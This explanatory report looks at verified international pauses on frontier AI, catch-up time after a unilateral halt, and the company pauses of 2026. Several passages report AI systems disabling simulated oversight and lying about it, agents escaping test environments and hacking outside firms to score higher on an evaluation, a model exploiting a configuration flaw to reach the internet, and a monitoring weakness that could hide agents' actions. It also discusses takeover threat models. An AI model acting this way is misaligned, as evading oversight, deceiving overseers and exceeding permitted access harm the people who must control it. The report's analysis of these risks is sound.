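# Verified international pauses on frontier AI, and how they differ from a rival winning during a pause

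## What a pause on frontier AI is, and what counts as surviving

A pause on frontier AI is a halt to building AI systems more capable than the strongest ones that exist. "Frontier AI" means the strongest general-purpose systems at a given time, together with the effort to build their successors. Most proposals would stop only the work on stronger models and let people keep using the AI products they already have.

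Supporters of a pause mostly worry about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) and the chance that its developers won't be able to control it. In a pause, one company can stop development, one government can stop every company on its territory, or several governments can stop development together and check on one another. The type of pause determines who keeps building in the meantime, and therefore who is likely to hold the technology at the end.

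### How developers build a frontier model

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 contributing experts, describes how developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they don't. Building a leading system from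 scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As an example of the current scale, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train its model GPT-6 Astra.

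Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware per copy than training one. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips), while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. The weights of the top openly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Because a finished model is easy to copy and hard to recall, pause proposals usually target training runs, which are large, slow and hard to hide.

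The line between the two is less clear than it used to be. Developers now get better answers from "reasoning" models by letting them work through a problem at length before answering, so extra computation during inference also increases capability.

AI progress depends on algorithms as well as chips and data. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and Barnett cites estimates of that reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, developers could train an equally capable one with 10^21 FLOP after a little over six years at the low estimate, or after about twenty months at the high estimate. Any limit on compute alone therefore weakens over time, at a rate nobody knows precisely.

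In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of AI agreements, Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses: inference for customers, capability research that trains stronger models, and safety research that makes models less likely to cause harm. A pause stops the capability research and lets the other two continue.

Gan also separates two sources of danger. "State hazard" comes from models already in use and adds up with every month of use. "Step hazard" comes from moving to a stronger model, because nobody can be sure beforehand how it will behave. A pause removes the step hazard at once, but the state hazard remains, though safety research can reduce it. A pause is therefore worth having only if somebody uses the time to learn how to make AI safer. In Gan's calibration, one year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36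 percent of what it would have been. He fitted that number to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the real one.

### Why some researchers fear extinction, and why others do not

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Training can produce it because developers shape a model's behaviour without being able to directly inspect or fully predict the goals it learns. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward can also be a poor measure of what people want. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was right, without improving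 the answers.

This kind of error is a nuisance in a game, but the argument for catastrophe supposes it in a system that plans, persuades and writes software far better than any person. Most goals are easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so a system with the wrong goal could have reason to resist correction and gather power. If it is also much more capable than its overseers, they may fail to stop it. Hatred of humans plays no part in this, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Barnett and Scher (2025) take the strongest position. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence in the near term, with human extinction as the likely result. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an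 international halt.

Critics dispute several parts of the argument. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. One respondent to the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought the real danger was slow damage to society, such as growing inequality, rather than rogue AI. The philosophical paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the leading versions of the claim that advanced AI would be hard to switch off, and concludes that a clearer view of the problem may cast doubt on some traditional arguments for existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger seriously, argue that because people live across the planet and can adapt, an argument for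 extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, and that evidence for one step does not establish the next.

The evidence so far bears mostly on the early steps. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that systems at that time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This behaviour, now seen outside the laboratory as well, is good evidence that capable systems can pursue a goal in ways their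 developers would never endorse. It is much weaker evidence on the main point of disagreement, which is whether people could regain control of a system far more capable than themselves.

### Who stops, and who can check

A unilateral pause is a halt by one company or one country that does not bind its rivals. A company pauses voluntarily and can resume whenever its managers choose, and outsiders may have little evidence beyond its word that it has stopped. A government can use courts and inspectors to enforce a national pause, which makes domestic cheating harder, but it cannot stop foreign developers.

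That gap is the standard objection to a national pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, told Nautilus that a temporary American pause might get China interested in a joint one. Both are guesses about how China would react, and no government has tested either.

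A developer may also pause unilaterally for practical reasons rather than on principle, such as to repair a fault after a serious incident or after discovering that its model is misaligned. The time it spends stopped, while rivals may continue, is its recovery period. OpenAI went through a short one in the summer of 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and Heath's report, relayed by the newsletter thezvi, says OpenAI paused the training of Astra for two weeks. That August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if the safeguards in its latest report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nothing in OpenAI's decision obliged Anthropic, or a laboratory in China, to wait, so a fault that took a year to repair could have given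 rivals much more time to move ahead.

A verified pause, sometimes called a verified moratorium, is an international halt to frontier AI development in which each party can check that the others comply. Barnett and Scher use "Halt" for a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems that lasts until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades.

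*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts an argument from critics of a moratorium that two states may both be better off if both stop, yet each has an incentive to continue while the other keeps its promise. A treaty that nobody can check leaves that incentive in place and leaves each side suspecting the other of cheating. With checks, each state can make its restraint conditional on the other's. Fithian and Holliday's own plan assumes that the United States and China each want to pause only if they can confirm that the other is pausing, and it requires no trust or goodwill between them. Barnett similarly argues that sustained restraint of almost any kind needs international verification, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

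The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who now number more than 31,000, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, but they did not specify how to verify it. Later that year, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a draft treaty. States would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and meet at least once a year to review the limits. Miotti expected the limits to fall as algorithms improved. An international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that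 it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Developers have long since built systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the American and Chinese governments have so far declined to slow AI through regulation. The more detailed designs of 2025 and 2026 include Barnett and Scher's Halt, the US–China "verified slowdown" covered in Axios' *First look* (2026), and a ten-year pause that Fithian, Holliday and their co-authors would build into the chips themselves.

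### Four ways it could end

A survival outcome is an end state in which AI has neither killed humanity nor permanently taken away its control over its own future. Two of the four end states below qualify.

| End state | What it means | Survival outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans are left alive. | No |
| Permanent loss of human control | People may be alive, and even prosperous, but they can no longer steer civilisation or recover the ability to do so. | No |
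| Survival on the first builder's terms | The company or state that built superintelligence first keeps it under control and decides how everyone else lives with it. | Yes |
| Survival with the choice still open | Nobody has built superintelligence, and people can still decide whether, when and how to build it. | Yes |

Loss of control can begin without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow version, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until people have no realistic way to take them back. Delegation counts as loss of control only if the loss is permanent. They also list irreversible collapse, in which people live on but cannot restore a viable civilisation. If AI caused such a collapse, that would count as a failure even if no machine ended up in charge.

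Survival on the first builder's terms requires the builder to have solved the alignment problem, or to have been lucky, and then to have used its advantage to gain power over others. The terms might be generous, or they might amount to a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Barnett and Scher list a stable global authoritarian regime among the catastrophes to avoid, separately from loss of control. This report still counts such a regime as survival because humans still control the future. That is a low bar, and someone living under the regime might reasonably see little to celebrate.

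The open choice also differs in that it is not final. People who still have it can choose badly, and extinction, loss of control or rule by whoever builds superintelligence first can still follow. A verified pause aims to keep the choice open for as long as the pause lasts. A rival that builds superintelligence during someone else's recovery period ends that choice for everybody, whether or not its AI is aligned.

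## What happens when one side pauses alone

If the actor with the most advanced AI (the leader) stops work, it doesn't immediately lose its lead. How long it can stop to repair a fault or do safety research without losing that lead depends on the catch-up time. This is the number of months its nearest rival (the follower) needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

In Gan's economic model, a side with a six-month lead can pause for more than six months before the follower catches up, because part of the follower's progress comes from the leader and ends when the leader stops.

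### How a follower catches a stopped leader

A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods by publication, copying, hiring or theft. Gan assumes that each month, research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. If the gap is G, the follower's capability grows by a + δG per month.

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

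dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap was G₀ at the moment of the halt, then t months later it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The quantity u is the follower's progress from the leader divided by its progress from its own work at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower was getting four times as much from the leader as from its own work.

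The raw lead is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt would cover the gap at its full speed, a + δG₀, so the raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

T*/raw lead = (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u

With no diffusion, this ratio is 1 and the obvious guess is correct. The ratio rises with u because the follower copies a share of what it has not yet learned, so diffusion fades as it approaches the stopped leader. It has to close the last part of the gap with its own research.

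Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgments that the raw lead is about six months and that catching up would take about twelve. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion accounts for u/(1 + u), or about 80 percent, of the follower's initial progress. If the gap at the halt is 100 points, the formula gives the following path.

| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
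|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower would have closed the gap by month six at its original pace of nearly 17 points a month. Instead, almost a third of the gap remains at that point, and the follower is closing it at less than half its original pace.

Gan calculated the 80 percent as the share that would make the two judgments consistent, rather than by measuring how much any real laboratory copies. The result is sensitive to those judgments. With the same twelve-month catch-up, a raw lead of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and a raw lead of eight months implies 58 percent. Nobody has measured a catch-up time directly, because no leader has stopped for long enough.

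A fuller version of Gan's model includes growing computing power and faster research as models improve. He fitted it to the same two judgments, so the original follower again catches up in twelve months. A follower that is also six months behind but gets only 41 percent of its initial progress from diffusion catches up in 7.6 months. One that gets nothing from diffusion takes 6.0 months, or 4.4 if it also has as much compute as the leader. A leader can therefore pause much longer without being caught by an imitator than by a rival with a strong research programme, even if both start the same number of months behind.

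A government could try to lengthen the catch-up time, which is 12 months in the fuller version. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, raises it to only 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for restrictions on its hardware, raises it to only 13.5. Gan does not model what either policy would cost or whether it would work.

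### When the leader slows down instead of stopping

A leader that wants more time for safety could also slow to a speed v instead of stopping. The gap then moves toward (v − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the rate at which copying closes the gap. If v is at least as large as a, the gap never closes. If v is smaller and both sides continue for long enough, the follower overtakes. The follower's total progress may be far faster than its own research while it is behind, but it has nothing left to copy once it draws level, so the leader only has to match the follower's own research.

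In the 100-point example, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the speed both sides kept before. A leader that slowed to 5 points a month would stay ahead indefinitely, with the gap settling at about 12 points. It could then stop completely for only about three months before losing its lead, compared with twelve at the start, so its engineers would have a quarter of the time to repair any serious fault they discovered. If the leader slowed to 2 points a month instead, it would lose its lead after about 18 months.

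Gan's fuller version expresses the threshold as a share of compute. A leader at full speed puts half its compute into capability research, and it could cut this to about 0.86 percent of its total compute without letting the follower pass. If it cuts to 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because the pace of research in the model rises only with the square root of compute, and because at equal capability the follower's research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace. Squaring 0.131 and multiplying by the leader's original share of one half gives 0.0086, or 0.86 percent.

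This number deserves little weight as a guide to policy because it assumes the follower's own research is no stronger than what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. That assumption comes from the fitted inputs, and a real follower could be much stronger.

A leader that pauses alone does not necessarily lose the race when the follower passes it. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower continues and overtakes it. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, so the leader restarts with 64 times as much as it had when it paused, while the follower has had nobody to copy since it moved ahead.

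The result depends on the leader accumulating chips throughout a three-year halt, and on the follower doing nothing decisive with its temporary advantage. Gan notes that even a temporary lead may be valuable because of what its holder can do with it. RAND, the American research organisation, has modelled a related danger, in which economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting constraint on the rival. Its model tracks the gaps between two economies in how good their technology is, how intensively they use it and how much hardware they have. If the feedback is strong, a country that falls a year or two behind might not be able to catch up by spending more.

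### How far ahead the United States is

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts American firms seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors and says chip export controls helped create that lead. This is within the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months. Under Gan's constant-speed formula, if the lead is seven months and catching up takes twelve, diffusion would supply about 70 percent of the follower's progress.

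The estimate is becoming outdated because it comes from a forecast for 2026 and predates models from later that year. According to the same forecast, Washington's decision to allow exports of powerful AI chips could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. If so, Chinese laboratories could do more research of their own and would catch up with a paused leader sooner, even if the measured lead were still seven months.

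A national lead also doesn't protect a single company that pauses alone. An American developer that stops still has American competitors, and some may be level with it. If one of those keeps working, it will immediately pull ahead.

Concern about the lead has already changed one company's promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules, which had pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is close to Gan's in making a pause depend on a large enough lead. But it leaves the company with no commitment to pause when competition is closest, which is also when a developer has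 the strongest incentive to neglect a fault.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to countries. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and that America mainly needs to protect its advantage by not making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, both times after its models had escaped their restrictions. The August pause followed a July hack that hit the AI company Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services.

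OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on customer products. Many jobs involving Astra stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety work.

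OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden is permanent, because its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference it monitors. A developer that restarts after a fault may therefore run more slowly than before, and could fall behind by more than the weeks it spent stopped.

The September pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India dated it to 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on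 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September.

OpenAI's September pause is over. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found several ways onto the live internet, which OpenAI then closed. It also barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

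Outsiders could not fully check the repairs either. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

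Anthropic paused some of its work but did not stop developing models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Rivals kept releasing products in the meantime. On 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*, 2026). During the September pause, Anthropic launched a new model on the 22nd (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and Google announced another on the 30th (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

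These releases don't show that anyone gained from OpenAI's absence. Frontier models take months to train, so the developers had probably done most of the work before OpenAI stopped. Any gain would appear in later models, where it would be hard to separate from other influences.

The pauses were also very short by the standard of Gan's model. In the 100-point example, the leader would lose about 6 points during a complete halt of 11 days. The 2026 pauses are therefore little evidence of what would happen if a fault took a year to repair, which would use up the whole gap.

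### Whether stopping alone leads others to stop

Gan's catch-up calculation assumes that the follower keeps going whatever the leader does. Supporters of stopping first think a rival might stop too, and there are some signs that rivals would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined.

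*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why wanting to pause isn't enough. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. Progress also raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. That risk depends on the most advanced technology either firm has, so a firm that stops alone is still in danger from its rival. While the risk is low, each firm continues whether or not the other stops. Once the risk is high enough, each would like to stop, provided the other does too.

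In the model, the race ends if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At some point, the proportional gain in profit from a further step falls to the level of the disaster hazard, and the step is not worth the risk even for a firm whose rival had frozen its technology. A firm that stops there can expect its rival to notice and stop too, because the rival now faces the same choice. Both firms know that one can end the race by stopping alone, so neither goes further.

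The result changes if a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random lag. If the lag is long, the firm that stops first may lose ground for a long time to a rival that doesn't yet know it has stopped. Racing forever can then be self-sustaining, and in the model this makes disaster certain. If the lag is short enough, and payoffs meet a technical condition, both firms always stop eventually. They overshoot the safe stopping point by an amount at most proportional to the average lag.

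But quick detection also makes waiting more attractive. Each firm would most like to stop second, after seeing that the other has stopped, and it loses little by waiting if it expects to find out quickly.

The two effects work against each other when firms also suspect that the rival may be reckless and never stop. Both firms race until disaster if trust is very low, while two sensible firms almost certainly stop if it is very high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome can sustain itself, and faster detection can at first make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop, which destroys the arrangement in which both stop early. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only when detection is even faster, because a firm that stops alone then gains enough from its rival's quick response.

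The events of 2026 loosely fit this picture. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, and Anthropic reported its partial pause 13 days later, but there is no evidence that one caused the other, and other developers went on releasing models. Those developers may have thought the risk too low to justify stopping, or may not have trusted their competitors to follow. Fudenberg and Koh cannot say which. They also assume that a firm that stops can never restart, whereas OpenAI was training again within days or weeks. A company risks less by trying a pause it can reverse, but such a pause gives rivals less reason to believe the company has left the race.

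The online essay *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that a follower with no chance of winning might as well lose in a way that leaves it alive, by pausing first. Once the follower shows that it has stopped, the leader no longer needs to hurry and can spend time making its AI safer. If there is a 30 percent chance that the leader responds by pausing, and its pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 10 percentage points, then the follower's pause cuts the risk by 3 points on average, without giving up anything the follower could have won.

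The argument needs four things to be true of the follower:

- It cannot catch up while both sides keep their present speeds.
- The leader won't slow down enough on its own to let it pass.
- It would rather survive under the leader's rule than see AI take over.
- There is no worthwhile prize for coming second.

The leader must be able to tell if the follower resumes, and must be sure of staying ahead if both restart. It must also expect that no technical breakthrough during the pause will let the follower win.

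These are demanding conditions. A Chinese government seven months behind, with more chips on the way, has little reason to think it can't catch up. It may also regard American control of superintelligence as nearly as bad as losing control to a machine. The essay concedes that second place could be worth a great deal if AI advances gradually and defence is easier than attack. It also concedes that the leader could make the follower's position more hopeless by racing harder, which would increase the danger the strategy is meant to reduce. The argument is most useful for a follower that has already lost, and even then the leader needs a way to check that the follower has stopped.

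One argument for the leader stopping first is that this can delay superintelligence for everyone, even if nobody else pauses, because followers imitate the leader. If Chinese laboratories depend on American methods and chips, an American pause slows them too, whatever Beijing intends. Gan's formula supports this. In the 100-point example, nobody advances the frontier for a year after the leader stops, and the follower then advances at about a fifth of the old pace.

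Critics accept that the follower would slow down but point out that the gap still shrinks. A leader that pauses early, while its models are fairly safe, has less room to stop later, when a pause might matter more. In Gan's model, the leader can regain part of its lost lead. If it stopped for six months and then resumed its old speed, its lead would grow from 31 points to about 69 in another six months. But to regain that lead, it has to return to full speed with a stronger and possibly more dangerous AI model.

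## How a rival's win differs from a verified pause

A leader that stops alone may never regain its lead, and a rival may then build superintelligence first. For everyone but that leader, this outcome is very different from a verified pause, in which rivals stop too. The two can feel much the same to the leader, because its own work has halted either way.

| | A rival wins while the leader is stopped | A verified pause holds |
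|---|---|---|
| Whom does the halt bind? | Only the company or country that stopped. | Every country able to build frontier AI. |
| Who has the first superintelligence? | The rival. | Nobody, for as long as the pause lasts. |
| How much safety work comes first? | What the rival did while hurrying, plus anything it learned from the leader. | What all the parties do during the pause, which could last years. |
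| Can people revisit the choice? | No. | Yes. They can extend the pause, end it or change its terms. |
| Is the danger over? | Only if the rival controls its system and nobody else builds one that escapes control. | No. A party may cheat, or the restart may go wrong. |

If a rival wins, superintelligence has been built and the outcome, good or bad, is settled. A verified pause only postpones that risk, so survival ultimately depends on restarting development safely.

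### If the rival loses control of its system

Barnett and Scher conclude that a Chinese win would be about as bad as an American one. They argue that a superintelligence built by either country would probably be misaligned, and would then cause extinction regardless of who built it.

Barnett and Scher expect misalignment partly because developers in a race move quickly. Developers need time to notice and fix problems, so a developer in a hurry will solve only the easiest ones. Barnett and Scher also doubt that a government could use superintelligence as a weapon, since the system would probably have its own goals.

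If frontier AI would lead to disaster no matter who builds it, a paused developer gains nothing by restarting early to beat its rival. It would only cause the disaster itself, perhaps sooner than the rival would have.

This depends on alignment being very hard, which Barnett and Scher list as an assumption readers may dispute. If a hurried developer had, say, an even chance of keeping control, half the time people would live in a world the winner had shaped, and it would matter a great deal who won.

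### If the rival keeps control

*2028*, a May 2026 policy paper from Anthropic, is mainly about this second possibility. It argues that authoritarian rule has always had limits because it needs human enforcers to watch and punish people, and that AI could do that work at a scale no police force could match. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. It also predicts that a government could put a new hacking or weapons-targeting capability into use within weeks.

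Anthropic therefore wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It estimated the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. Its main proposals are stricter chip controls and a crackdown on "distillation attacks", in which a lab uses fake accounts to collect a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them.

The paper presents an American lead as good for safety. It warns that in a close race, companies would release models with fewer checks and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also says talks with China on AI safety are likely to go better when America is far ahead.

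Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories take less care, and reports that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The test is good evidence about misuse by customers but weaker evidence about who could control a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in 2026, even though American models were better at refusing malicious requests. Anthropic also competes with the companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

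A winner might not be able to impose its terms on other countries. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence probably wouldn't free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To escape that threat, the owner would need either to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once or to build a nearly perfect defence.

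Destroying a rival's nuclear arsenal means finding every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried warhead. The operation would have thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it. Even with a perfect missile defence, bombs could have been smuggled into cities beforehand. Fearon points out that North Korea, with a tiny economy, already deters invasion by far richer countries. He allows one exception, AI that can control the minds of selected people, and says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems acting on their own.

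If Fearon is right, a Chinese win would not let Beijing dictate to Washington the way *2028* might lead a reader to fear. It could still be very bad for people in China and for countries with no nuclear weapons and no protector.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Every probability in this example is invented. The purpose is to show what the comparison depends on.

Suppose a rival in a hurry has a 30 percent chance of keeping control of its superintelligence, and if it fails, people either die or lose control of their future for good. Then the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 30 percent.

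Suppose a verified pause has begun instead. It has a 60 percent chance of holding until researchers know how to restart safely, and AI built after that has a 70 percent chance of staying under control. In the other 40 percent of cases, the pause breaks down and a race resumes. The chance of survival is then 25 percent, a little lower than in the original race because the parties have more chips and less trust.

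Chance of survival = (0.60 × 0.70) + (0.40 × 0.25) = 0.42 + 0.10 = 0.52

The pause is ahead by 22 percentage points, and it would stay ahead even if it were quite unreliable. If h is the chance that it holds, the pause does better whenever

0.70h + 0.25(1 − h) > 0.30

which means h has to be above about 11 percent. The bar is low because failure costs little here. People end up in a race only slightly worse than the one they would have had anyway. If a broken pause were always fatal, for instance because it led to a war that nobody survived, h would have to be above 43 percent.

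Several changes would put the rival's win ahead.

| Change to the example | Survival after a rival's win | Survival with a verified pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 52% |
| The rival has a 60% chance of keeping control | 60% | 52% |
| AI built after the pause has only a 30% chance of staying under control | 30% | 28% |
| The pause has only a 10% chance of holding | 30% | 29.5% |
| The pause has a 40% chance of holding, and failure is always fatal | 30% | 28% |

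Optimists about alignment disagree with Barnett and Scher about the second row. Someone who thinks a hurried developer will probably keep control has much less reason to want a pause for the sake of survival. The third row describes a pause in which safety research achieves almost nothing.

The example gives survival under a dictator the same value as survival with the choice still open. Someone who thought life on the rival's terms was worth half as much would count the rival's 60 percent as 30 percent, and would again prefer the pause unless it was likely to end in a dictatorship too. The example also starts on the day the pause takes effect, so it leaves out the chance that governments never agree to one.

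### What a simulated race adds

Gan simulates the comparison in more detail, although his inputs are also judgements rather than measurements. In his simulation, two countries develop AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months.

In the model, a catastrophe is any catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, which is broader than extinction. A hazard of one percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year.

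These are the results in Gan's main case, which assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either reaches the final level.

| What the two countries do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

The figures for the pauses include the danger after development restarts. They are based on the assumptions that the leader uses its research compute for safety during the pause and that nobody cheats in a mutual pause.

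Pausing alone does almost as well as pausing together because in both cases the leader spends a year on safety research and then finishes first. When it pauses alone, it restarts just as the follower draws level. The 29 percent is therefore the probability of catastrophe when the leader stops for as long as it can and still wins, not the probability when a rival wins.

A mutual pause can last longer than a unilateral one. A leader that pauses alone has to restart by month 12 or be overtaken, while two countries that have both stopped can wait two or three years. In the model, the second year of a pause cuts the risk from 27 to 7 percent. A fourth year would only lower it from 2.3 to 1.5 percent.

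If the leader pauses alone for 12 months but uses all its compute to serve customers and does no dedicated safety research, it loses its lead and the probability of catastrophe is 71 percent.

Cheating could reverse the ranking here as well. Suppose, crudely, that a 24-month mutual pause either holds completely, leaving a 7 percent risk, or collapses at once into the full race, leaving an 80 percent risk. It would need about a 70 percent chance of holding to beat the leader's successful 12-month pause. The required chance is much higher than in the invented example because the alternative here is much better than a rival's win.

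Gan's risk estimates depend largely on their inputs. Gan took a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for a single developer at full speed from the AI Futures Project. If that chance is 25 percent instead, the estimated risk from a race between the two countries falls from 80 percent to 28 percent.

The risk also depends on the pace of development. If the same progress takes 36 months, the risk from racing is 87 percent, and the best pause by the leader alone reduces it to 49 percent. Mutual pauses still reduce it further, to 26 percent with a 24-month pause and about 10 percent with a 36-month pause. Nearly all of that 10 percent comes from the follower, because Gan assumes it learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If an agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, the risk with a 36-month pause falls to 1.5 percent.

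The simulations give Anthropic's case some support. Halving diffusion lets the leader pause alone for longer, which lowers the risk from 29 to 18 percent. But this works only if the leader uses its longer lead to pause. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, American laboratories are still releasing much stronger models in 2028.

### If the first arrival does not end the danger

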